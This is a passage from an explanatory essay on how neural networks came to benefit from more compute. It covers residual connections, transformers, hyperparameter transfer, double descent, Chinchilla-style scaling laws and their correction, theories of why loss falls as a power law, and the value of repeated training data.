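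In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a method that got around this by training the layers one at a time before training them together. According to Yudkowsky, it worked for networks with fewer than a dozen layers.

Support vector machines, the rival method that also stopped benefiting from compute, had a different limit. A support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. There is a single best boundary, and once the computer has found it, further computation changes nothing. Adding examples would use more compute, but with standard methods the computation needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. The program also compares examples by a measure of similarity that a person usually chose in advance, so it cannot learn a better way of describing them.

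Yudkowsky's other sign that more compute could not be put to use, the 107 models in the Netflix contest, is less clear. In *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) report that their 107 sets of predictions were 8.43% more accurate than Netflix's system. This won them a $50,000 prize for the year's best progress, but the million dollars required 10%. A blog post, *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), quotes the team's technical report, in which blending 11 results gave an 8% improvement, so the other 96 added less than half a percentage point.

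The extra compute may have achieved little because the data, rather than the methods, was the limit. Bell and colleagues found each step harder than the last, "presumably because we've already exploited most of the clues in the data". Winners of a related contest in 2007 reported in *Who Rated What* (ERCIM News) that very different techniques picked up very similar patterns, which made it hard to improve predictions beyond a certain point. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, who were among the winners of the million dollars, wrote in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009) that training the whole collection as one big model would be ideal but would take too much computation. Nobody knows whether training it that way would have helped. The failure of deep networks is better evidence, because researchers built them and saw them do worse.

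### Getting signals through many layers

Researchers removed the vanishing gradient in several steps. Around 2010 they began to replace the S-shaped function with a simpler one, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Its slope for positive sums is 1, so it does not shrink the signal. They also gave units with more inputs smaller random starting parameters. Otherwise, a unit that adds up a thousand inputs would produce a much larger output than one that adds up ten.

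Even with good starting values, a network's values can drift during training, and normalisation corrects for this. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer so that they average zero and have a standard spread across a batch of examples. Transformers use a variant that rescales the numbers representing each token. With normalisation and better starting values, researchers could train networks with tens of layers.

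He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, then showed that adding layers could still increase a network's error. They trained networks of 20 and 56 layers on 50,000 small photographs, and the deeper network had higher error on both new photographs and the training photographs. The higher training error rules out overfitting, where a network does well on the training data and badly on new data. The 56-layer network could have matched the other by copying its 20 layers and using the remaining 36 to pass the result along unchanged, but the training procedure did not find this solution or one as good.

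Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients caused the problem, because they had used normalisation and checked that the gradients were of a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not fix it in their tests. They suspected that deep networks of this kind learn exponentially slowly, but left the cause open.

A residual connection makes deep networks easier to train by adding the input of a small group of layers to the group's output. If the layers compute F(x) from an input x, the group passes on F(x) + x, so the layers only have to learn how to change their input. If no change is needed, training can push their parameters towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input exactly. When training works backwards through the network, the connection also adds 1 to the slope of F, so a signal can reach the early layers even where that slope is tiny. The connection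 needs no extra parameters and almost no extra arithmetic.

The effect was clear on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. He and colleagues measured how often each network's first choice of category was wrong:

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer networks need twice as much arithmetic per image as the 18-layer ones. Doubling the compute raised the error slightly in networks without shortcuts but lowered it by almost three percentage points in networks with them. A 152-layer version with shortcuts lowered the error further, to 21.43%.

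### Recurrent networks and transformers

Language posed an additional problem because passages contain many tokens. Until about 2017, most language networks were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a running summary with each one. Engineers can train it on many passages at once, but it must process the tokens within each passage in order, so Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors can help. Long passages also bring back the vanishing gradient, because the training signal has to travel back through every step. The most successful recurrent design, long short-term memory (LSTM), has gates that protect parts of the summary from being overwritten, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

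Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each token, attention in each layer computes how relevant every earlier token is and averages their stored information, weighted by relevance. A token can therefore use information directly from another token a thousand places back. During training, the whole passage is available, so the network can process all its tokens at once. A recurrent network needs 1,024 sequential steps to read 1,024 tokens, while a transformer needs only as many as its layers require. A trained transformer still has to generate new text one token at a time.

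Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers on the same text. LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but they fell behind on later ones. Transformers kept using the additional context.

This ability requires extra arithmetic, because the network has to compare every token with all the earlier ones. From the operation counts that Kaplan and colleagues give, the ratio of this arithmetic to all the rest is about the length of the passage in tokens divided by 12 times the network's width. For GPT-3, which reads up to 2,048 tokens, that is at most about 1.4%. If a network of the same width read a million tokens in this way, the comparisons would take nearly seven times as much arithmetic as everything else.

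It is uncertain how much the growth of neural networks depended on the transformer. Researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs before 2017, so they might have found another way to enlarge them. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba, published in 2023, can process a passage in parallel during training, and have matched transformers of up to a few billion parameters on standard language tests. This suggests that parallel training was at least as important as attention.

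### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Before training starts, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, the loss jumps around or grows. Developers can try dozens of values on a small network, but not on the largest networks, where a single run may use the whole budget.

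The best training settings for a small network may not suit a large one. When He and colleagues went from 56 layers to 110, their usual learning rate was slightly too high for training to get started, so they used a tenth of it for about the first 400 updates. Widening a network causes a similar problem. Each unit adds up one product for every unit in the previous layer, and common training methods change every parameter by about the same amount in each update. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so if the layers are twice as wide, the same learning rate changes each unit's output by about twice as much.

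Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a method to compensate for this, called maximal update parameterisation. It reduces the learning rate of most layers in proportion to width and adjusts the starting values to match, so that each update changes a layer's output by a similar amount at any width. The best learning rate for a narrow network then stays close to the best for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes tuning a network of 40 million parameters and using its settings for one of 6.7 billion. The large network did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) adds preliminary evidence that networks trained with this method may also need fewer parameters to reach a given loss.

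### Overfitting and double descent

Classical statistics gives a reason to keep networks small even if training goes well. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A line has two parameters and will pass near all the points. A curve with ten parameters can pass exactly through every point, but it then also follows the noise and may swing wildly in between. As a model grows, its error on new data should therefore fall and then rise. Researchers in the 1990s often repeated a rule, listed by Lawrence and colleagues, that a network should never have more parameters than there are data points.

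There were early exceptions. In the same paper, a face recognition network with 364 times as many parameters as training points generalised better than smaller ones. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a general pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Later that year, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in residual networks and transformers, most clearly when some training examples had wrong labels.

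At the peak, there is essentially only one way to fit every training point, including the noise, and the resulting fit is usually jagged. With many more parameters, there are countless ways to fit the points, some much smoother. Training that starts from small random values often settles on one of the smoother solutions, although nobody has fully explained why this happens in large networks.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a network needs far more parameters to fit data smoothly than merely to fit it, as Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* describes. Fitting n data points takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is how many numbers describe each point. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000. Smoothness matters because a tiny change to an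 image should not change its label. The proof shows that a network must be large to fit data smoothly, but not that a large network will do so. Bubeck considers smoothness a prerequisite for generalising well, though the proof does not establish this.

Very large networks can still overfit. He and colleagues also trained a residual network of 1,202 layers on their 50,000 small photographs. It misclassified fewer than one in a thousand of the training photographs but 7.93% of new ones, compared with 6.43% for their best 110-layer network. The larger network did worse even though both had far more parameters than there were photographs, and so should have been past the peak.

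Large language models have mostly avoided overfitting in a simpler way, by repeating little of their training data. GPT-3 was trained for only about half an epoch, so it had little chance to gain by memorising particular passages. Overfitting becomes a greater concern when developers repeat the same data many times.

### Limits to depth

Some of the remedies have limits. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Wenfang Sun and colleagues found that nearly half the layers in several popular families of language models contribute less than expected. They attribute this to the way most transformers normalise the input to each part of a layer. This keeps training stable, but the values on the shortcut path still grow with depth, so the deepest layers change them relatively little. Scaling down the normalised values in deeper layers improved results in models of up to 7 billion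 parameters.

Attempts to improve on shortcuts can also cause problems. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, studied networks that replace the single shortcut with several parallel ones and learn how to mix them. These networks performed better, but the mixing changed the signals as they passed through, and training large versions became unstable. In a paper released at the end of 2025, they restored stability by restricting the mixing so it could not amplify the signals.

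More depth can also bring large gains in fields where researchers had given up on it. Networks for reinforcement learning have typically had only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues used shortcuts and normalisation to train networks of up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated movement tasks. The deep networks performed 2 to 50 times as well as the shallow ones, depending on the task.

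For predicting text, depth may matter less than this suggests. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main findings about how loss falls with scale using two-layer transformers that process only 100 tokens at a time. This fits the earlier finding that a network's shape has little effect on loss at a given size. However, their experiments were small, and a shallow network may not be able to solve the same problems as a deep one even if their average loss is similar.

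Better hardware also helped make large networks useful. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in 2012, had eight layers and a basic design from the 1980s. Its depth was essential to its accuracy, and graphics processors made it practical to train. Networks of this type could therefore benefit from more compute before anyone had invented batch normalisation or residual connections. But the same approach stopped working within a few years, when Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the compute of an 18-layer network and got a worse one. Neural networks benefit from more compute only with particular architectures and training methods, which engineers had to develop.

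## How fast the error falls as networks grow

Once engineers had network designs that kept working at larger sizes, they could measure how much each enlargement gained. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this at the Chinese company Baidu for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger shares of each dataset, roughly doubling the share each time. The work took as much computing as one graphics processor does in about 50 years. On every task, the error on new examples followed a power law,

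error ∝ 1/D^β

where D is the amount of training data and the exponent β sets how quickly the error falls.

The error of an estimate made by random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the sample size and β is 0.5. Most theories of learning predicted that β would be 0.5 or 1 for neural networks, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation, β was about 0.13, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error by about 45%.

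When Hestness and colleagues picked the best size of translation network for each amount of data, the error kept falling as the data grew. But when they kept the network at 17 million or 48 million parameters, the error levelled off towards a constant, as theory predicts for a network that runs out of capacity. Better designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster as data was added. For translation, a design that cuts the error by a tenth therefore helps slightly more than doubling the data, whether the dataset is small or large.

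### Scaling laws for language models

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made similar measurements on transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They fitted a separate power law for each resource when nothing else limited performance. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute by about 3.4%. The gains shrank if only the parameters or only the data grew. To avoid this, a network eight times as large needed about five times the data.

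Kaplan and colleagues used these laws to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more data. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times the data. Developers largely followed this advice. By early 2022 the biggest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most had trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

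*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that training a model with too many parameters for its data wastes compute. The DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection, and scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

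Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference in advice partly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, however much data they were testing, which skewed the comparison towards larger networks. Barkeshli and colleagues point instead to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which hold a large share of a small network's parameters. In their experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' result by leaving these tables out, and Hoffmann and colleagues' result by counting them.

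### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fitting the formula to the runs gives the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "her phone number is", for example, no network can reliably predict the digits that come next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text. Their sum is the reducible loss.

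Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). For Chinchilla, this is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows this estimate for Chinchilla and three larger training runs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
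| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.20 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10× | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.12 | 1.81 |

Training a network with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and halves the reducible loss, from about 0.25 to about 0.12. The total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81, because most of it is an irreducible floor of 1.69. At a loss of 1.94, the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. This rises to about 16% at 1.81 and would be about 18% at the floor.

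The formula also implies that adding parameters alone cannot eliminate the reducible loss. With 1.4 trillion tokens of text, it would stay above 0.16 even if the network were infinitely large. The formula assumes that the network trains on each token only once, so it does not cover training that repeats text.

### Why halving the loss takes a hundred or a million times the compute

Kaplan and colleagues' law suggests far worse returns. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The philosopher Toby Ord sees curves like this as evidence of poor returns.

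The two figures differ because the hundredfold increase in compute halves only the reducible loss, while the millionfold increase, under Kaplan and colleagues' law, halves the total loss, including the part that cannot be removed. They fitted that law to the total loss without a floor, although they wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because half of that is well below the floor of 1.69.

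For networks of the size that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the two formulas roughly agree. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.58 for a network with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Ten times as much of both, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to 2.13, a drop of 17%. Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a drop of about 21% for the same increase in compute. At Chinchilla's size the drop is only 6%, because further scaling can remove only about an eighth of the loss. An exponent of 0.05 therefore describes part of a curve that later flattens towards a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

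According to the formula, if developers always split their compute between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). With the 2022 values, this exponent is about 0.15, three times that of Kaplan and colleagues.

### The correction of the 2022 fit

The 2022 values were themselves slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from a published chart by reading off each point's position and colour. They found that the formula's published values fitted these results badly and that the stated margins of error were implausibly small. Margins that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

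Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program averaged the error across runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper added to the problem, because it raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16, and increasing both parameters and data tenfold lowers it to about 0.07. The reducible loss falls a little faster with compute than in the original fit, but there is less of it left to remove.

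The correction also resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. The published formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, as their two other methods of analysis recommended. The corrected formula also gives about 20. It implies that, starting from Chinchilla, multiplying either the parameters or the data by ten would lower the reducible loss to about 0.11. A ratio of 20 is best only when the goal is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers train small models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run.

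### Why the loss keeps falling

If a network had only one pattern to learn, its error would fall along an exponential curve once it had enough data, dropping quickly and then levelling off. Barkeshli and colleagues compared exponential curves with power laws on their own training runs, allowing for a floor in both cases. As the data increased, the power laws fitted 50 to 100 times better, measured by squared error. The usual explanation is that a network has a very large number of patterns to learn, ranging from common and obvious to rare and faint. With each increase in scale the network learns more of them, but the next ones are always harder to learn or matter less often. Researchers disagree about why the patterns are distributed this way.

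In one theory, the rate depends on the dimension of the data, meaning how many numbers it takes to tell one example from another. A network has to fill in answers between the examples it has seen. If the examples lie along a line, halving the gaps between them takes twice as many examples. On a surface it takes four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. Error therefore falls as a power law, and it falls more slowly in higher dimensions. In a 2020 version of the theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, the exponent for parameters is about 4/d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) applies similar reasoning to the amount of data.

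This theory would explain why Hestness and colleagues could not make the curve steeper with a better design, since the dimension is a property of the data. But the theory is hard to test on text because estimates of the exponent vary widely. An exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 implies about 53. Much of that difference comes from how researchers treat the error floor.

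Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn many separate skills, some needed far more often than others to predict text. Suppose the skills are ranked from most to least common, and the kth skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, and their total is proportional to 1/n^0.34. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of 0.34. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the loss falls smoothly because it averages over thousands of skills.

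The skills theory also predicts how the two exponents are related. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it needs much more text to learn the rare ones, and a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. The original 2022 fit gave 0.28, which is close. The corrected fit has a parameter exponent of 0.35, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26. The measured value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so the theory, at least in this simple form, does not match the better measurement.

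*Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) bases its explanation on the strength of patterns in the data rather than their frequency. In photographs, for example, overall brightness is a strong pattern and fine texture is a weak one. Training tends to pick up strong patterns first. In a curve-fitting problem from *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), training fits the broad shape first and uses more complicated curves only for what remains. Weak patterns take more examples to tell apart from noise. The error falls fast if strength drops quickly from one pattern to the next. If it drops slowly, which Bi and Calhoun call redundancy, a long tail of weak patterns keeps the error high.

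Bi and Calhoun's theory predicts that in a mixture of several kinds of data, the most redundant kind sets the slope of the error curve. It also predicts that developers could make the curve steeper by processing their data to reduce redundancy, which would help far more than a one-off improvement. But the proof starts from a method that compares examples by a fixed measure of similarity, as a support vector machine does. To extend it to transformers, Bi and Calhoun assume that the distribution of strengths stays much the same while the network learns its own way of describing the data.

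### Predicting the slope from the text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) go further than these theories by predicting the exponent for a particular body of text. They use two measurements. The first is how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, its strength is proportional to 1/n^β, where β is not the β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The second is how much easier the next token is to predict when more of the preceding text is known. Given the last n tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to 1/n^γ.

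The argument then has three steps.

1. In a text of D tokens, chance produces false links between tokens, with a strength of about 1/√D. A network can learn a real link only if it is stronger than this.
2. The longest distance at which real links stand out is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2β)). More text lets the network use words from further back.
3. The reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, so it is proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

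If β were 1, for example, a network would need four times as much text to make use of context twice as long.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on simple stories written by language models and on Wikipedia articles. They measured γ as about 0.33 for the stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia, then trained two kinds of transformer on different amounts of each text. In both cases the loss fell at close to the predicted rate, although they had not fitted any part of the formula to the measured curves.

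It is the strongest result among these theories because it could easily have failed. However, the prediction covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, so it gives no exponent for parameters or compute. Both datasets are tiny by commercial standards. Counting every possible sequence of words is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. They therefore cannot yet predict a slope without training networks first. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, which they do not expect of shallow networks.

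Barkeshli and colleagues tested a more basic assumption, that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. Natural language has many power laws. For example, the most common words are far more frequent than the rest. So they built data without any. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links, then generated sequences by stepping from point to point along randomly chosen links. All the points appear about equally often, and the correlation between two steps falls exponentially with the number of steps between them. The loss of small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

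Power laws in the data therefore aren't necessary for a scaling law. They may still affect how steep it is, because without them both exponents were much larger than those for real language. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on text from progressively simpler language models, the last of which chose each word based only on the previous one. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Cagnetta and colleagues could be right about what sets the slope for natural language, even though the smooth decline has a more general cause that nobody has fully identified.

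### What a fitted curve leaves open

A fitted formula describes runs researchers have already done. Using it to predict the error of a much larger run assumes that the same trend continues. The theories do not guarantee this either, because they assume there are always more patterns of the same kind left to learn.

Even so, predictions from small training runs have held up for much larger ones. In one of their analyses, Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best size for Chinchilla from experiments that used at most about a two-hundredth of its compute. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its formula included an irreducible loss.

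Longer extrapolations are much less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their results curved slightly at larger scales, so small and large runs led to different predictions. For a network of 10 trillion parameters, they estimated the best number of training tokens as 216 trillion with one method and 1,425 trillion with another. The fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues later found probably explains much of this gap, but it went unnoticed for two years because both methods gave similar answers within the tested range.

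The floor is even harder to estimate, because nobody has trained a network that reached it. Researchers infer E from how the curve bends while the loss is well above it. The correction raised E by about 0.13, half of what the original formula had counted as Chinchilla's reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their results well with no floor. Barkeshli and colleagues also question the formula itself, because a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D was more accurate.

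E also depends on the text, on how it is divided into tokens and possibly on the type of network. In the units that Branwen used, the fitted floor is roughly 0.6 bits per character, slightly below the 0.7 that people achieve. The comparison is rough because the texts are different, but it provides no evidence that human performance is the limit.

A smooth average can hide a lot of variation between tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that performance on some tasks stops improving or gets worse as the average loss falls. They also tested standard formulas that predict a model's score on a task from its loss. The errors were about four times as large for new families of models as for new training runs of the kind used to fit the formulas.

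### Evidence from the largest models

The companies with the largest models rarely publish their losses, so most public scaling laws come from much smaller networks. The main exception is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), which reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has fallen below 0.8 for later models. These numbers cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

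Pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A single scaling law would not produce this pattern if compute had grown at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase in compute would remove the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the decline would slow down.

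Either compute grew much faster in 2026 or OpenAI found better methods or data. Pachocki's post is evidence for better methods, since he suggests that a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the research group METR who similarly considers more efficient use of compute a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. In Hestness and colleagues' terms, OpenAI seems to have shifted the whole curve downwards as well as moved along it.

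Anthropic followed in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan helped lead the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Each company tests its models on its own code, so their losses cannot be compared directly. Both curves show the loss still falling in late 2026, at scales far beyond those of the published experiments. But the companies plot loss against time instead of compute, so outsiders cannot use the curves to check whether the exponents measured on small networks still hold.

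## Data and repeated training passes

A company with enough money can buy ten times as many chips and train a network with ten times the parameters, but it may not be able to find ten times as much good text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that each year web text grows by about 3%, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months and web text in about 78 years.

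In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, adding parameters does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data, so that part stops falling when the supply of text stops growing. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but the formula does not cover repeated text.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which a network sorts into ten classes. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) trained small networks on subsets ranging from 10 images to all 60,000. The networks went through their images many times, and Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss each reached on new images. For every subset, more compute lowered the loss until it reached a floor, and only more images lowered that floor. The whole experiment took about 46 hours on one graphics processor, so compute was never scarce.

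Larger networks did not get below the floor either. With all 60,000 images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters, and bigger ones did worse. Bryant and Liu describe this with the formula

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing, about 2.30 for ten digits. D is the number of different examples, and T is the total number seen, including repeats. Unlimited training removes the b/T^β term. A larger network then lowers the first term of h but raises the last, which represents overfitting. Even at the best network size, the loss is still above E, and only a larger D can bring it closer to E.

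This formula predicted unseen results better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests on images, physics and text. One of the two exceptions was predicting results for the full MNIST collection from the smaller subsets. The best size also depends on the training method, and experiments with language models suggest that stronger measures against overfitting can remove the upturn.

### What a repeated token is worth

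*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) used more than 400 trained language models to measure how much repeating data hurts performance. The largest network, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same network was trained with the same compute on one pass over 178 billion tokens, about four times as much text.

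Further passes helped less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the text are then worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. Further passes can't raise this above 16 times.

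In this formula, the benefit of another pass can fall to zero but not below. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, including those with 44 epochs, because the networks began to overfit. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token.

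Lovelace and colleagues then trained networks with the settings each formula gave as optimal. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger network's loss was about 0.09 lower.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated training tokens relative to fresh ones. If two passes over a billion tokens give a network the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In networks of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when the whole run came to 20 tokens per parameter or fewer,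 and after about ten passes when it came to 300.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether large networks tolerate repetition less well than small ones. Chai and Xiong found that the answer depends on whether the larger network also gets more text. When the training set was fixed at one billion tokens, a network with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after about four. When the amount of web text grew in proportion to the network, the best number of epochs stayed near four at every size. Networks tolerated fewer repeats of computer code than of web text.

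Chai and Xiong's results also imply a limit on useful compute. For half a billion unique tokens, the fitted curve reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, within the range tested, adding parameters or epochs makes the network worse. With a billion tokens, the compute limit is nearly four times as high. But they trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting that makes a large difference here.

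### Unlimited compute on a fixed text

Kim and colleagues trained networks on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, their best loss was 3.75, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, making it harder for a network to memorise particular passages. For the larger networks, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With the higher weight decay, every increase in size lowered the loss, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay tenfold cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

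Kim and colleagues gained more by training several networks separately on the same text and averaging their predictions, as the Netflix contestants had done with their 107 models. Networks that start from different random values learn somewhat different things from the same text. Kim and colleagues project that an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

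That figure is an extrapolation. The best system that Kim and colleagues trained combined five networks of 1.4 billion parameters and performed as well as if it had 3.75 times as much text, compared with 2.09 times for a single network of that size. The advantage stayed roughly constant as they increased the text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but Chinchilla trained on nearly 900 times the larger amount.

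They also tried the method on an existing 3-billion-parameter language model, which they trained further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher together than one copy trained on 73 billion. This suggests that the method needs about 17 times less data, but some of the gain came from better training settings, which the copy trained on 73 billion tokens did not have.

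### Diffusion language models

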